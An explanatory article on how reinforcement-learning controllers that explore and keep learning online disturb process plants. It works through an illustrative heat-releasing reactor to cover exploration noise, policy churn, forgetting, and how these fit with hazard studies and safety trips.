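# Exploration and online learning by controllers in operating process plants

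## Plant control, hazard studies and controllers that learn

Chemical works, water treatment plants and power stations run under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and software adjusts valves and pumps to keep those quantities where the operators want them. Most of this software follows rules that an engineer set in advance. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the software instead tries actions, scores the results and learns to favour the actions that scored well. Some controllers built this way keep learning after they take charge of a real plant. They may choose an action partly to gain information (exploration), and they may change their own control rule using data from the running plant (online learning). Both practices are hard to reconcile with how the process industries manage danger, because safety reviewers assess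 a controller as it is at the time of the review.

An imaginary reactor, invented purely for illustration, makes the terms easier to follow. Its reaction releases heat, and a flow of coolant carries the heat away. It has these settings:

| Feature of the illustrative reactor | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 80 °C |
| Alarm | 90 °C |
| Automatic trip | 100 °C |
| Coolant valve, normal position | 50% open |
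| Coolant valve, permitted range | 20% to 80% open |
| Controller sets the valve | once a minute |
| Time constant of the temperature | about 20 minutes |
| Length of a shift | 12 hours (720 valve decisions) |

The time constant $\tau$ measures how slowly the temperature responds to the valve. In the simplest kind of response, the process has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$ of its eventual change after a time $t$ (Skogestad, 2023, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*). This is 63% after one time constant and 95% after three. If the controller opens the valve further and leaves it there, the reactor takes about an hour to show nearly the whole effect. It has shown about 5% when the controller makes its next decision, one minute after opening the valve.

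This arithmetic holds only for small moves around 80 °C. Heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes heat-releasing (exothermic) reactions as particularly demanding to control because they tend to be unstable and may depend on continuous cooling. If cooling falls too far behind the heat released, the reaction runs away.

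### Loops, layers and trips

The thermometer, the controller and the coolant valve form a control loop. In the 2023 guide to securing industrial control systems from NIST, the US standards agency, a sensor sends a measurement to the controller, which calculates a command from that measurement and a target value, the setpoint. An actuator, such as a valve, then carries out the command. The loop is needed because of disturbances, such as cooling water that arrives warmer in the afternoon. Skogestad's working definition of control is the active use of a plant's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints.

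Loops can also be stacked, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. The bottom layer, called basic or regulatory control, consists mostly of PID controllers. A PID controller corrects a single quantity according to its present error, its accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. This layer acts within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). The layer above, called advanced or supervisory control, adjusts the setpoints of many basic loops together. It often uses model predictive control, in which a program plans its next moves with a model of the plant and replans at each step. Some plants add an optimisation layer that computes the most profitable operating point, though Skogestad notes that industry usually leaves this job to people or to the control layers. He recommends that each layer respond four to ten times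 more slowly than the one beneath it. At a ratio of three or less, the layers start to interfere with each other.

All of this serves normal operation. Safe operating limits, the documented bounds on variables such as temperature, pressure and level, lie outside the normal operating range, and different equipment keeps the plant within them. When the reactor reaches 90 °C, an alarm alerts an operator, who has some time to act. At 100 °C the safety instrumented system takes over, using its own sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state. According to NIST, plants often keep this system independent of ordinary control so that a control system failure does not disable it too. An event in which the safety instrumented system has to act is called a demand.

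HSE allows a plant to claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years, for an ordinary control system. Its figure for an operator in a well-designed system is perhaps one failure to respond correctly in every ten alarms. On the imaginary reactor, if every missed alarm ran on to 100 °C, control system failures would place a demand on the trip roughly once a century. If an exploring controller, with nothing broken, pushed the temperature past the alarm once a month, it would produce 1.2 demands a year, above HSE's limit of one a year for a safety system in "low demand" service. HSE expects designers to prevent control failures from placing more demands on the trip than it was designed for, but a learning controller could do that without failing in the usual sense.

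### What a hazard study does with a deviation

Designers get their expectations about demands largely from a hazard study, usually a HAZOP (hazard and operability study). The British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024). A leader, a recorder, designers, operators, maintenance staff and specialists go through the plant section by section. They combine a guideword such as "less" with a quantity such as coolant flow to identify a deviation from intended operation, in this case "less coolant flow". The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, which safeguards are already in place, and whether further action is needed.

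For the illustrative reactor the entry might run as follows. Coolant flow could fall because the valve sticks, because a pump stops or because the controller closes the valve to its 20% limit. The temperature would climb past the alarm and, in the worst case, the reaction would run away. The safeguards are the alarm, the operator and the trip. The team might judge that a temperature alarm comes too late and ask for a coolant flow meter with an alarm of its own. (HSE prefers a direct measurement of cooling water flow to a signal that the pump has stopped, and for good reason: a pump can spin happily against a blocked pipe.)

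HAZOP has known limits. Pasman and Rogers point out in *HAZOP* that the sessions are so tiring that good practice restricts them to half a day, that nobody can guarantee the team has thought of everything, and that operators often never see the results. Plants tend to repeat the study about every five years, and they change gradually in between. The IChemE Safety Centre has built a revalidation method around these "creeping changes", and one of its examples is a safety system that is called on more often than its designers assumed.

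A learning controller can drift from its reviewed version much faster than pipework can. The hazard study examined one exact policy with particular learning settings and limits. A controller that retrains every night would go through about 1,800 new versions before the next five-yearly study. Whether each version needs approval under management of change, the formal review that precedes alterations to a plant, is a separate legal and practical question.

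### Reinforcement learning and why it explores

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set out the method in terms a plant engineer would recognise. The state $x_t$ describes the plant at time $t$, for instance its temperature and concentrations. The action $u_t$ is what the controller does about it, here the position of the coolant valve. A cost $\phi_t$ scores the outcome, say by the distance from 80 °C plus the price of the coolant. Much of the field speaks of a reward to maximise, which is the same thing with the sign flipped. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns measurements into actions, and learning means searching for the policy with the lowest expected total cost:

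$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\,\phi_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later costs relative to immediate ones. The sum matters because the reactor responds slowly, so a valve position with a low cost this minute can lead to a temperature with a high cost in half an hour.

The algorithm is not given these expected costs, so it has to estimate them from experience. In the simplest version, each time the controller tries an action $u$, it moves its estimate $Q(u)$ towards the cost it observes. An action it never tries keeps its initial estimate. If the controller settles on 50% open because that has worked so far, it will gather no evidence on whether 45% would hold the temperature just as well and save coolant. The actions that reveal most about how a process behaves are seldom the ones that hold it steadiest, a dilemma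 that control engineers studied under the name of dual control before reinforcement learning became popular.

A common exploration method, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the lowest estimated cost most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With ε at 1%, the reactor's controller would make about seven random choices in a shift, and any of them could land at the 20% end of the valve's range. Each is a probing move, a single change to a valve, pump or setpoint made for exploration. Other algorithms draw every action from a bell curve centred on the preferred value. All 720 decisions then include a little exploration, and which ones count as probing moves in the plant's records depends on how the term is defined.

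Learning requires exploration, but the exploration need not happen on the live plant. A controller can make its worst mistakes in a simulator. Some algorithms, including the widely used Q-learning, can also learn from data that a different controller generated. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on stored data, such as years of plant history, with no trial actions on the plant.

### Four arrangements

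The word "learning" is used for controllers that behave quite differently after training. Projects differ in whether the policy changes in service and, independently, in whether the controller explores on the live plant.

A fixed policy keeps the same parameters while in service. Normally it does not explore either, though if its designers trained it to draw actions from a bell curve, they have to switch the randomness off. One case in the survey is harder to classify. McClement and colleagues trained a neural network entirely on simulated processes to tune ordinary PI controllers (PID without the rate-of-change term). The network has a memory, so once installed it infers the type of process from plant measurements and adjusts the tuning to suit. Although its training has ended, the loop's behaviour still depends on what the plant has recently done.

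Periodic retraining means collecting operating data, updating the policy at intervals and installing the new version. Bloor and colleagues give the example of Gil and colleagues, who controlled the acidity of open photobioreactors, ponds in which algae grow. They trained a policy offline to imitate an existing PID controller, then fine-tuned it daily on the real installation. This counts as online learning even though the policy may stay fixed between updates. Exploration is optional. The controller can add probing moves between updates, or it can collect data only during ordinary operation, which teaches it little about actions it never takes.

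Many pharmaceuticals and speciality chemicals are made in batches, so a controller can be updated between one batch and the next. Petsagkourakis and colleagues, also in the survey, first trained a policy on an approximate model of a bioprocess and then adapted it from batch to batch. The policy samples its actions from a normal distribution, so it explores during every batch it learns from. Training on the model first keeps the number of these batches small. The policy outperformed model predictive control in three case studies, but the processes were simulated, so a spoiled batch had no real consequences.

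Under continuous updating the policy can change after every action. The textbook algorithm SARSA computes, at each step, how wrong its last prediction was,

$$\delta_t = \phi_t + \gamma\,Q(x_{t+1},u_{t+1}) - Q(x_t,u_t),$$

and shifts the estimate $Q(x_t,u_t)$ by a fraction of that error. On the illustrative reactor this would mean up to 720 updates in a shift. Such a controller almost always explores on the live plant. It could in principle learn only from the disturbances that come along anyway, but the proof that Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, finds the best policy assumes sufficient exploration. Bloor and colleagues found little work in process engineering that uses SARSA, and they see a persistent gap between successes in simulation and industrial use of reinforcement learning generally.

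For well-understood plants, they also favour putting a learning controller in the layer that schedules setpoints, with proven regulatory controllers underneath to keep things stable. The imaginary reactor is deliberately set up differently. Its controller moves the valve directly, so a probing move reaches the coolant with no PID loop in between. HSE calls any learning system in direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. That guidance is old enough to describe parts of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, as drafts, but it does cover controllers like the reactor's.

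### Safety during training and after deployment

Claims that a learning controller is safe can refer to different periods and different kinds of safety. Bloor and colleagues distinguish training safety, which covers exploration, from deployment safety, which covers a policy that has converged (stopped changing appreciably). They also distinguish statistical safety, where the controller respects a limit on average, from hard safety, where it respects the limit at every time step. Process plants typically need hard safety in both periods. Standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning mainly offer the weakest of the four combinations, statistical safety for converged policies.

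A safety limit that applies only on average can allow long violations. Suppose the reactor's designers required that the temperature be above 90 °C for at most one minute per shift on average. A controller that let it stay above 90 °C for an hour on one shift in sixty, and never on the other fifty-nine, would comply. A stricter formulation, which the survey uses for its general problem, caps the probability of being outside the limits at each step. Even a cap of one in a thousand would permit an average of 0.72 minutes outside them per shift. Hard safety means a cap of zero, and much of the interest in safety filters, software that checks each proposed action before it reaches the valve, comes from the hope of achieving it.

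The distinction between training and deployment also fits some arrangements better than others. A policy that is trained in a simulator and then fixed does all its exploring where it can't hurt anyone, but it may perform differently on a plant that the simulator only approximates. A controller that updates continuously is still training while it runs the reactor, and it may never converge on a policy that anyone could certify.

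## How deliberate probing moves disturb a running plant

A controller that is still training on the live reactor has to try different moves, which depend on its learning algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, lists ε-greedy and eight more advanced exploration methods. For someone running a plant, the probing moves come from four sources: random choices, added noise, policies that are random by design, and objectives that reward the controller for reaching unfamiliar states. An engineer can switch off some of these, but not all, without stopping the learning.

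### Where probing moves come from

Random choice is the simplest. Under ε-greedy control,

$$u_t=\begin{cases}\arg\min_u Q(x_t,u) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon\\ \text{a random permitted action} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

Setting ε to zero ends the probing at once. The controller keeps learning by comparing predicted costs with observed ones, but only for the actions it already prefers. Designers usually start with a high ε and shrink it. In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues used a simulator to train a controller for ten-day batches that make a natural pigment. They started ε at 0.99 and cut it by 1% after every 100 simulated batches. At that rate, the share of random actions falls below 1% after about 46,000 batches, or 1,250 years of operation. They expect such controllers to continue training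 on the real plant afterwards.

Valve positions vary continuously, and a common recipe for continuous actions is to add noise to whatever the policy $\mu$ prefers:

$$u_t=\mu(x_t)+n_t$$

The noise $n_t$ can be a fresh, independent draw from a bell curve each time. It can also follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which carries over most of its previous value:

$$n_t=(1-\theta\Delta)\,n_{t-1}+s\sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi_t$$

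Here $\xi_t$ is a standard normal draw, $\Delta$ is the time step, $s$ sets the size of the noise, and $1/\theta$ is roughly how long the noise stays correlated with its past values. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which introduced DDPG, used this noise for physical systems with inertia. In DDPG the exploration is separate from the learning rule, so an engineer can remove the noise and keep the updates. The usual practice, as in the *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024), is to leave the noise on during training and turn it off in use. This doesn't help a plant whose controller trains while in use.

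The noise also does not necessarily fade. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the available software had no built-in way to reduce it as training went on, although reducing it generally gave better and more consistent policies in their simulated tasks. Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, got good results with no added noise. But their method trains an ensemble of networks, and much of the exploration comes from differences in the networks' starting values, so setting the noise to zero in such a controller would not stop it from probing.

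Policies that are random by design draw every action from a bell curve:

$$u_t\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu(x_t),\,\sigma(x_t)^2\right)$$

The widely used algorithm PPO draws each action $u_t$ from a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its probing is hard to separate from its learning. It moves the centre towards actions that turned out better than expected, by an amount proportional to $(u_t-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If an engineer makes the controller always apply the centre, $u_t-\mu$ is zero and the centre stops moving. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide to the algorithm, notes that the policy typically becomes less random as training proceeds, but a plant could not rely on this tendency to limit the probing.

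Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced, goes further and pays the controller for randomness. In terms of costs, it solves

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\phi_t-\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t))\big)\right]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how spread out the choice of action is and $\alpha$ sets what the spread is worth. Like Q-learning, this algorithm can use another controller's data, so it can keep updating while the plant applies only the centre of the curve. It learns less well that way. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried it without noise on four simulated walking tasks, and it reached between 68% and nearly 100% of its usual score. With the noise on, a later version of the algorithm holds the average randomness at a constant target.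 As Hollenstein and colleagues point out, the controller must then keep up its randomness whether or not it has already found the best policy.

The last family has no dice to take away. It subtracts a bonus for uncertainty from the cost, so that the controller minimises

$$\phi_t-\lambda\,\hat\sigma(x_t,u_t)$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is how unsure the controller's model is about what will happen next. *SOMBRL* (2025) uses a bonus of this kind, and *MaxInfoRL* (2024) rewards the information that an action is expected to yield. Simpler versions count visits. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes bonuses that shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so a state the plant has visited 100 times attracts a tenth of the bonus of one it has visited once. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the incentive and lets the model go on learning, although a policy trained with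 the bonus keeps its habits until further training removes them. For a process plant this is the most worrying family. The model is least sure about states the plant has rarely visited, and a well-run plant has rarely been near its limits.

### What the reactor's lag does to noise

On the imaginary reactor, suppose the controller adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the valve position. A move of more than 6 points is then a three-standard-deviation event, with a probability of 0.27% each time. Over the 720 moves in a shift,

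$$1-(1-0.0027)^{720}\approx 0.86$$

so there is an 86% chance of at least one. An operator watching the valve would notice it. The thermometer would hardly show it, because the next move replaces it a minute later.

The 20-minute lag averages the rest of the noise in the same way. If $y_t$ is the valve position that the temperature has in effect responded to, measured from normal, then $y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+(1-a)\,n_t$ with $a=e^{-1/20}\approx0.951$. Independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves

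$$\sigma_y=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{1+a}}\approx 0.16\,\sigma$$

or 0.32 points. Noise that persists for a time $\tau_n$ gives the temperature time to follow, and leaves about $\sigma\sqrt{\tau_n/(\tau_n+\tau)}$.

| How long the noise persists | Spread at the valve (points) | Spread after the 20-minute lag (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent each minute | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 5 minutes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 minutes | 2.0 | 1.4 |
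| 2 hours | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The valve has the same spread of positions in every row, but how long a move lasts matters more than how big it is. Suppose each percentage point of valve opening, if held, eventually changes the temperature by 1 °C, and an ε-greedy controller closes the valve from 50% to its 20% limit, the largest closing move available. If the next decision reverses the move a minute later, the temperature rises by 1.5 °C. If the valve stays at 20%, the temperature reaches the 90 °C alarm after eight minutes and the 100 °C trip after 22.

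These figures don't include the policy's own corrections. A competent policy would cancel much of a slow temperature drift, so the most troublesome noise is too slow for the lag to smooth out but too fast for the policy to correct. For this reactor, that is noise with a timescale of roughly 20 minutes.

Noise settings borrowed from other fields can be badly wrong for a plant. Hollenstein and colleagues took their Ornstein–Uhlenbeck parameters from a widely used software package, with values of $\theta=0.15$, $\Delta=0.01$ and $s=0.1$ on a scale where the permitted range runs from −1 to 1. That noise persists for about 670 decisions, which is 22 seconds on a robot that makes 30 decisions a second but 11 hours, nearly a whole shift, on the reactor. Its standard deviation at the reactor's valve is about 5.5 points.

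The plant's lag smooths out independent noise, which protects the temperature but also limits what the controller can learn about it. Raffin and colleagues observed on real robots that successive independent perturbations can cancel each other, which makes for poor exploration. Researchers have therefore moved towards noise that persists from one step to the next. Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, recommend partly persistent "pink" noise as the default for continuous control, and *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) proposes time-correlated sampling for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution. The controller learns about the temperature only when the noise moves it, so no noise setting allows learning without disturbance.

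Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues (2024) proved in *Pink Noise LQR* that in a linear system under a given linear policy, the persistence of the noise affects the expected cost but not the expected path. They also found that near the target, the noise dominates the cost and changes which policy is best. A plant held at its setpoint stays near the target, so a controller that learns under noise may settle on a policy better suited to the plant with noise than without it.

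### Why a heat-releasing reactor can be worse

The simple lag assumes that the reactor always returns towards 80 °C at the same pace. As a heat-releasing reactor warms, the extra heat from its faster reaction offsets part of the cooling. For a departure $\Delta T$ from normal,

$$\tau\,\frac{d(\Delta T)}{dt}=-r\,\Delta T-K\,n$$

where $K$ is 1 °C per point and $r$ is the strength of the tendency to return, equal to 1 near 80 °C. Suppose that $r$ falls to 0.5 at some higher temperature. The time constant doubles to 40 minutes, and each point of valve opening is eventually worth 2 °C. Noise that persists for 20 minutes now leaves a spread of 2.3 °C instead of 1.4 °C. At $r=0$ the reactor has no tendency to return at all. Below zero a small push grows by itself, and the controller has to catch it with whatever cooling the valve has left.

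The errors are also lopsided, since hot excursions last longer than cold ones. Cold excursions can also be dangerous later, because the reaction slows, unreacted material builds up if the feed continues, and it can all react when the vessel warms. Pan and colleagues warn that an unconstrained policy may often lead to thermal runaway. The warning is reasonable, but it comes from general argument, because their case study was a simulated culture of cyanobacteria in which thermal runaway could not occur.

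### Timing, neighbours, valves and alarms

The risk from the same noise changes with the plant's condition. If warm cooling water held the reactor at 86 °C for a shift, only 4 °C below the alarm, and the policy made no corrections, the 20-minute noise would have about a one-in-ten chance of pushing the reactor past 90 °C during that shift. Independent noise would have almost no chance of doing so. Neither ε-greedy nor added noise adjusts for the plant's condition unless someone programs it to, so probing continues unchanged even during a pump changeover.

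The lag protects only the temperature. Coolant flow and pressure respond fully to every move within seconds, so a fast 30-point stroke may upset other users of the cooling water before the reactor temperature changes noticeably. If four identical reactors share a main and probe independently, their combined demand has a standard deviation of 4 points of one valve's travel, twice that of a single reactor. If all four run the same software with the same random seed, their moves coincide and the standard deviation rises to 8 points. Simultaneous probing also distorts what the controllers learn. A controller that opens its valve just as a neighbour's demand lowers the pressure will underestimate the valve's effect.

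Valve wear, however, favors the 20-minute noise. With independent noise, the reactor's valve would travel about 1,600 points a shift, equivalent to sixteen full strokes, and would reverse direction some 480 times. The 20-minute noise needs only about 360 points of travel, though it disturbs the temperature 4.5 times as much. Raffin and colleagues had a similar wear problem with a robot that uses tendons to move its flexible neck. They had to stop the trial with independent noise early because it was damaging the tendons. They then used noise that depends on the robot's state and changes only every few steps, and the robot learned to match the precision of an existing model-based controller.

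Probing can also hide faults. An early sign that a cooler is gradually fouling is its valve sitting slightly further open than before. With one reading a minute and independent noise of 2 points, an operator could detect a 1-point shift by averaging 16 readings, which takes 16 minutes. If the noise persists for 20 minutes, independent readings come only about every 40 minutes, and the same confidence takes nearly 11 hours. If probing sets off alarms, operators learn to discount them or engineers widen the alarm settings. Either response weakens a safeguard that, on HSE's figure, already fails perhaps one time in ten.

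### The probing that engineers already do

Engineers were disturbing plants on purpose long before reinforcement learning. In a step test, an engineer takes the loop out of automatic control, moves the valve by a few points and waits. On the reactor, a 3-point step held for an hour would move the temperature by nearly 3 °C and show the size and speed of the response.

A pseudo-random test gathers more information from smaller moves. The valve might switch between 48% and 52% at times that look random but follow a fixed sequence. Its standard deviation is 2 points, the same as the noise in the earlier example, but it can never make a 6-point move. Near 80 °C, where the simple lag holds, a reviewer can confirm on paper that the test by itself cannot push the temperature more than 2 °C from normal, whatever the switching times. With several valves to test, engineers move one at a time or choose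 sequences that do not line up, which avoids the confusion that arises between neighbouring learners.

Extremum seeking runs continuously and comes closest to a learning controller. It adds a small, regular wave to a setpoint,

$$u_t=\hat u_t+A\sin(\omega t)$$

and checks whether cost rises or falls in step with the wave. It then moves the average $\hat u_t$ in the cheaper direction. The wave has to be slow compared with the plant's response, so it is persistent by design, but its size $A$ and its frequency are fixed in advance. The average can still wander, and needs limits of its own.

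Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, put the whole problem on a mathematical footing. A dual controller, as Mukha and Kako summarise the idea, has two aims: to control the process as well as current knowledge allows, and to experiment on it so as to control it better later. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) shows how both can fall out of one expected tracking error. With $y$ the plant's next output, $\bar\gamma$ the predicted best operating point and $\tilde\gamma$ the error in that prediction, the controller minimises

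$$D=\mathbb E\big[\lVert y-\bar\gamma\rVert^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[\lVert\tilde\gamma\rVert^2\big]$$

The left-hand term penalizes moving the plant away from the best known point, and the right-hand term rewards moves that are expected to sharpen the prediction. The controller therefore probes only when the expected reward outweighs the penalty. It does not account for a reactor's alarm margin unless someone adds that margin to the cost function.

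Exact dual control is infeasible for most real plants. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that finding the optimal dual controller is intractable in general. It also recalls that, for a standard class of linear problems, running a near-optimal controller does not produce enough information to work out the optimal one. A controller that never probes may therefore never learn what it needs to, and some adaptive controllers develop other problems when they get too little information. Process control researchers have tried approximations. Bloor and colleagues report that Byun and colleagues used PPO to train controllers that optimise a batch process while identifying its parameters.

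Engineers can account for a step test in a hazard review because they announce the test, limit its size, supervise it and end it. Operators who know about the test do not mistake its effects for a fault, and they can refuse it when the plant is running badly. The limit lets the review team work out the worst case beforehand. Someone stands by to put the valve back, and after the test the plant returns to the condition that the hazard study described. By default, continuous exploration has only one of these features, the limit, and on the reactor that limit is the valve's whole permitted range.

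Added noise does not depend on the state of the plant, so engineers could draw all 720 values before the shift, discard any sequence with a move beyond 4 points or a long run in one direction, and give the operators the list. With soft actor-critic, engineers could draw the random numbers in advance but could not list the valve moves, because a neural network turns each number into a move whose size depends on the reactor's state and on the latest update. Engineers could not prepare any list for a controller that seeks out uncertain states, because the state it seeks next depends on what it learned in the last hour.

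## How online updates change a controller between shifts

A controller's behaviour keeps changing after an engineer switches off all deliberate probing if online learning continues. Each update alters the policy, so the same temperature reading can lead to a different valve position next week. Some of this change improves control, but much of it does not, and some occurs in operating conditions unrelated to the new data.

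### One update, from reading to valve

Suppose that at 14:07 a reactor is at 81 °C and the controller sets the coolant valve to 52% open. A minute later the thermometer reads 80.9 °C. The controller stores the state, the action, the cost and the next state as one record in a memory called a replay buffer. To learn, the algorithm draws a random batch of records, often a few hundred.

For each record it compares a prediction with what happened. Say that a network with weights $w$ had predicted a total future cost of 12.0 for a valve position of 52% at 81 °C. The observed cost was 1.5 and the discounted prediction for everything afterwards is 9.9, which makes 11.4. The error $\delta$ is −0.6, and the algorithm moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, to reduce it:

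$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_w Q_w(x,u)$$

In practice the controller averages this step over the batch. If it picks its actions directly from $Q$, this update also changes its policy. If it has a separate policy network, a further gradient step shifts that network's valve positions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. At 14:09 the new, untested policy sets the valve.

A policy with a single weight $v$ is enough to show how an update reaches conditions outside the data:

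$$u=50+v\,(T-80)$$

Suppose $v$ starts at 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree. After weeks of quiet running between 79 and 81 °C, the algorithm finds that a gentler response saves coolant with no drawback, and $v$ falls to 1.5. At 81 °C the valve now opens to 51.5% instead of 52%, which no operator would notice. The update used no readings from near 90 °C, but it also reduces the opening there from 70% to 65%, which on this reactor eventually leaves the temperature at least 5 °C higher than it would have been.

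Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the general version. After an update on the record $(x,u)$, the prediction for some other situation $(\bar x,\bar u)$ changes by about

$$\Delta Q(\bar x,\bar u)\approx \eta\,\big[\nabla_w Q_w(\bar x,\bar u)^{\top}\nabla_w Q_w(x,u)\big]\,\delta$$

The bracket measures how strongly the two situations depend on the same weights, and a similar expression holds for a policy network. In the one-weight policy, it is 10 × 1 for 90 °C and 81 °C, and 1 × 1 for 81 °C with itself, so the change at 90 °C was ten times as large. A reviewer can work that out on paper. But the networks that Tang and Berseth used for continuous control had two layers of 256 units, with over 65,000 weights between those layers alone. The bracket can then be large, small or negative, and it changes as the weights do. Sharing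 weights lets a network give a sensible answer at 84.3 °C when it has only been trained on 84.1 °C and 84.6 °C, so removing the sharing would defeat the purpose of using a network.

### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a policy changes in one update. They tested two widely used learning systems, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari video games. Both systems predict a value for every available action and prefer the action with the highest value. Both also keep an older copy of the network. When the copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers fed it and the current network the same stored game states and counted the states in which the preferred action differed.

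A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues had informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the true figure was about one. Over a full training run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Even after scores had levelled off, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at every update.

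The paper's best explanation for churn is deep learning combined with noisy updates. Replacing the deep network with a linear function greatly reduced churn. Freezing the stream of training data did not stop it, so steady feedstock is unlikely to prevent it in a plant. Most of the switches were between actions with different effects.

The more awkward finding for a plant is that setting ε to zero stops a controller's deliberate random moves but not necessarily its exploration. DoubleDQN learned many of the games well with ε at zero after a brief initial phase, because churn alone supplied enough variety. In several games, performance collapsed only when Schaul and colleagues removed both ε and churn from the system's behaviour. They also expect exploration through churn to be more consistent from one moment to the next than ε-greedy's random moves, so less of it would average out over the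 reactor's 20-minute lag.

These were games with at most 18 discrete actions, and the measure counts every switch equally. Applied to a valve, it would score a change from 50% to 51% the same as a change from 50% to 20%. Tang and Berseth measured continuous policies by how far the action moved, which suits a valve better. They found less churn in two continuous-control algorithms, TD3 and soft actor-critic, than in DoubleDQN, and suggest that separate policy networks and smoother physics may explain the difference. In simplified Atari-style games, the share of states where the preferred action changed rose above 20% as updates accumulated.

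They also found that PPO's limit on how far each update can move the probabilities of actions applies only to states in the current batch. In other states the policy can exceed the limit unnoticed, so it is not the safeguard an engineer might take it for. To address this, they draw a second batch of states and penalise any change in the network's outputs there. On a simulated four-legged robot, with a network four times the usual width, this raised PPO's average score from 3,014 to 4,917, so at least some of the churn was unnecessary.

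Later measurements give little reason to expect the problem to fade with age. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of changing tasks and found that churn grew worse as the networks lost their ability to learn. A controller that has worked through several winters and several suppliers' feedstocks has faced conditions more like those changing tasks than like a single game.

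Churn alone doesn't show whether the new policy is worse. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds each, and testing every policy along the way. They calculated how far the latest policy fell short of the best so far, as a fraction of the gap between that best policy and the average one (or the latest, if it was below average). A score of 0 means that the latest policy is the best yet, and 1 that it is no better than average. The median ranged from 0.02 on the easiest task, a lunar lander, to 0.44 on a two-legged walker. A plant that always runs the newest version will often run a worse policy than one it has already discarded. They recommend using separate test episodes to pick the best version, which takes only computing time on a simulated walker but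 would require more trials on the plant for a reactor.

### Forgetting, and the first weeks online

Updates erase some behaviour that the plant needs only once a year. Suppose the imaginary reactor loses a cooling pump for 30 minutes each year, and the controller has learned to cope. At one record per minute, the failure makes up 0.006% of a year's data. If the algorithm draws 256 records at random for each update, only about one batch in 70 contains any record of the failure. The other batches adjust the shared weights to suit normal running.

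The size of the buffer determines how long records of the pump failure stay in the training data. At one record a minute, a buffer of a million records, a common default, covers nearly two years, while one of 100,000 covers ten weeks. A simple precaution is to keep the rare records permanently and sample them more often than chance would.

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, trained controllers on stored data, partly by imitating the behaviour recorded there, and then let them learn online without that data. When the imitation continued online, the controllers imitated their own recent and much narrower experience, which rapidly erased what they had learned before. Freezing the imitated behaviour at the moment the stored data were removed gave substantially better results with three algorithms across seven groups of simulated tasks. A plant controller could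 lose earlier learning in the same way, because one that holds a temperature of 80 °C well generates almost no data at other temperatures.

Performance often drops when online updates begin after offline reinforcement learning, which is roughly the approach Gil and colleagues used with their algae ponds. The stored data contain little information about actions that the old controller never took, so the predicted costs of those actions are partly guesswork, and online learning starts to act on them. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures at this stage to diverging value predictions and rapidly growing errors on the original data.

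*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how long the drop in performance lasts. In 24 runs with simulated robots, the median time to return to the starting level was 12,000 steps, and the slowest run took 38,000. At one step a minute, the imaginary reactor would have about eight days of worse control in the typical case and 26 in the slowest. One group of policies for a hopping robot fell to an average score of 43, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, before finishing above 100. The average drop was about 60% larger when the researchers had altered the gravity, noise and rewards than when the task matched the stored data. They suggest keeping the offline policy as a fallback, or limiting aggressive updates early on.

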